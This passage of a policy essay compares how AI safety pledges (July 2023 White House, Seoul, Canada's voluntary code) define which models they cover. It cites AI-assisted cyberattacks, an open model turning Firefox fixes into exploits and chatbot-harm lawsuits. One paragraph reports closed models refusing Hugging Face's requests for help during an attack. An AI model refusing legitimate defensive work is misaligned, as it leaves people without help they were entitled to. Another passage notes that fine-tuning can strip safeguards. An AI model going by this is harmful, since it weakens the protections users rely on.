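Ergo is a useful test of the pledges because Amazon signed both the July 2023 and the Seoul texts. The pledges easily cover Ergo if the reference point for comparing models is fixed. If it moves as the best models improve, the July wording excludes Ergo, and the Seoul wording covers it only if a model about six months behind the best ones can still "match" them. A definition that allowed for a time lag would remove the doubt. On Raschka's figures, both Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro pass the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month test, and even a model ten months behind probably would.

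### Harm from systems behind the frontier

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency attributed the rise to widely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These frameworks are software that lets a model carry out an attack step by step, and developers built many of them for legitimate security testing. The NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

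These attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they don't require an ability that attackers lacked before. A developer that pledged to test new models for new dangers would probably not flag them. The account is limited evidence about which models pledges cover, though, because it doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, and a reseller might be offering the best closed model on the market. "Cheap" also doesn't mean weak by older standards, since the leading open models of late 2026 are far above the July 2023 frontier.

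Four months earlier, an expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) thought hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models took more technical skill and computing power to run. The two accounts may describe different groups of criminals, or the same criminals may have changed their habits over the summer.

Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes in its Firefox browser some time before users get the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, signed the Seoul commitments. But if the Seoul reference point moves as the best models improve, and GLM 5.3 was some months behind them, Zhipu AI could say that the commitments didn't apply to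 it.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, illustrates a different kind of harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, and other families later filed similar suits. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle several of the suits, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

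A model need not be among the most capable to cause the alleged harm, which depends on how the product treats a vulnerable user over weeks or months. Character.AI signed neither the White House nor the Seoul pledges. If it had signed the July 2023 text, its models would have been in scope only if they beat GPT-4. The September text would have covered its next flagship, but the red-teaming promise in both texts deals mostly with dangers such as weapons and hacking. Wider scope would have helped with this kind of harm only if the promises had also been different.

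### The case for a narrow scope

Anderljung and colleagues set out much of the case for singling out frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that it is hard to stop a model's abilities from spreading. If they are right, it is best to look for new dangers in the most capable models before release.

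A test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI flagship from July 2026, failed in every attempt. The institute had not planted a route into the network. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the result doesn't show that the models could evade a capable security team. Still, someone with time to test only one of these models should clearly have chosen one of the two Astra models.

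But dangerous abilities later reach weaker models too. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported a warning from the same institute that open models could soon have cyber abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. If the average lag of about four months also holds for hacking, which is uncertain, testing a frontier model gives defenders roughly that long to prepare. That is a good reason to test the strongest models first, but an ability still needs attention once weaker models have it, because many more people can then use it. Anderljung and colleagues' definition allows for this because it depends on what a model could do, regardless of how it ranks against others.

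Another argument is that new tests of older models may add little, because millions of people have used them and researchers have had time to find their faults. That is reasonable as long as the model and its surroundings stay the same. In the 2023 CNAS commentary, Caleb Withers pointed to a system built on GPT-4 that could design, plan and carry out scientific experiments, including some that involved synthesising chemical weapons. The July clause exempted GPT-4, but its record as a chatbot would have been poor evidence of what it could do with laboratory tools. The attack frameworks that the NCSC describes also add tools to existing models.

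Fine-tuning a released model can remove its safeguards, and it can also make the model better at a particular task. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that small models can match much larger ones at a given task if developers train them on sufficiently specific data.

A record of faults also helps only if someone can fix them. Michael Depp, another CNAS researcher, noted that the developer of a closed model can repair a reported flaw for everyone at once, whereas each user of an open model has to patch their own copy. Attackers can therefore learn from a careless report about a flaw that most copies still have.

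A narrow scope also spares small developers, who may not have the staff for elaborate tests. This is a strong argument against giving every developer the same duties as OpenAI, but a weaker one for exempting large companies' older and cheaper models, as explained in the reply to Tim Fist's point about narrow systems. Heavy duties can also hinder defenders. @IT reports that during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, closed frontier models refused the company's requests for help because of their safeguards, so it used a GLM model instead. That option might not have existed if every open model had to have equally strict safeguards.

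Defenders of frontier pledges can also reply that the scope is wider than it looks, because a model covered at release stays covered while people use it. In time, most models in use would be former frontier models that somebody had tested. The EU's Act works roughly this way for models above its line, and the number of such models grows every year. The White House red-teaming promise doesn't, because it applies to releases. Even a pledge that kept covering old flagships would leave out models that were never at the frontier, which make up at least seven of the 19 on Anthropic's list under the moving line.

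Finally, other laws may deal with what the pledges leave out. Garcia's lawsuit relied on general rules about defective products and negligence, which don't depend on a model's rank. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, applies to companion chatbots whatever model they run on. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a law for one kind of product doesn't address a downloadable model that is good at hacking. Legislators may also fail to pass the law that a narrow pledge relies on, as happened in Canada with a broad pledge.

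### Canada's wider code

In September 2023, the same month as the second White House pledge, the Government of Canada (2023) published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. It covers generative systems with general-purpose capabilities and doesn't define them relative to the frontier. The government's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples, all of which were already available. The code excludes tools for specific, low-risk functions such as correcting grammar.

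The code distinguishes between developers, who build systems, and managers, who run them. It also asks more of both when a system is widely available to the public. Counting the entries in its table of 18 measures gives these totals:

| | Any advanced generative system | System available for public use |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 12 | 16 |
| Managers | 5 | 6 |

Every developer has to assess foreseeable harms, check training data for bias, red-team the system, and keep a database of reported incidents. For a public system, the developer also has to arrange third-party audits before release, publish the system's capabilities and limitations, describe its training data, and offer a free way to detect what it generates. Managers monitor for harmful use after release and make sure people don't mistake the system for a human.

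This approach fits several of the cases above better than a frontier test does. It would cover all 19 of Anthropic's models and GPT-4.1 without anyone having to decide which model is stronger. Monitoring for harm and labelling a chatbot as AI also more directly address what the families say went wrong at Character.AI. Dividing duties by role and by public availability reduces the burden on a small firm without fully exempting its model.

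The code is less demanding about extreme risks. It has no capability thresholds, and none of its 18 measures commits a developer to hold back a model it can't make safe. Much of the wording is loose, so each company can decide for itself what counts as a "comprehensive" assessment or a "proportionate" measure.

The code's larger weakness is that several major AI developers are not among its signatories. The government lists 46, including Cohere, IBM and Salesforce, which also signed the September White House pledge. Many of the others, such as Mastercard and the bank CIBC, are better known for using AI than for building general-purpose models. OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, the companies behind the government's four examples, are missing from the list, as are Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The list gives no reasons for their absence. The breadth of the duties may have put them off,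 or they may have seen little reason to sign a separate code for one country.

The government meant the code to serve until its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act took effect. *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, by the Canadian law firm MLT Aikins, explains that the bill containing the act died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election. A new Parliament would have to introduce a new bill, so the code, despite its wide scope, still binds only the companies that chose to sign it.
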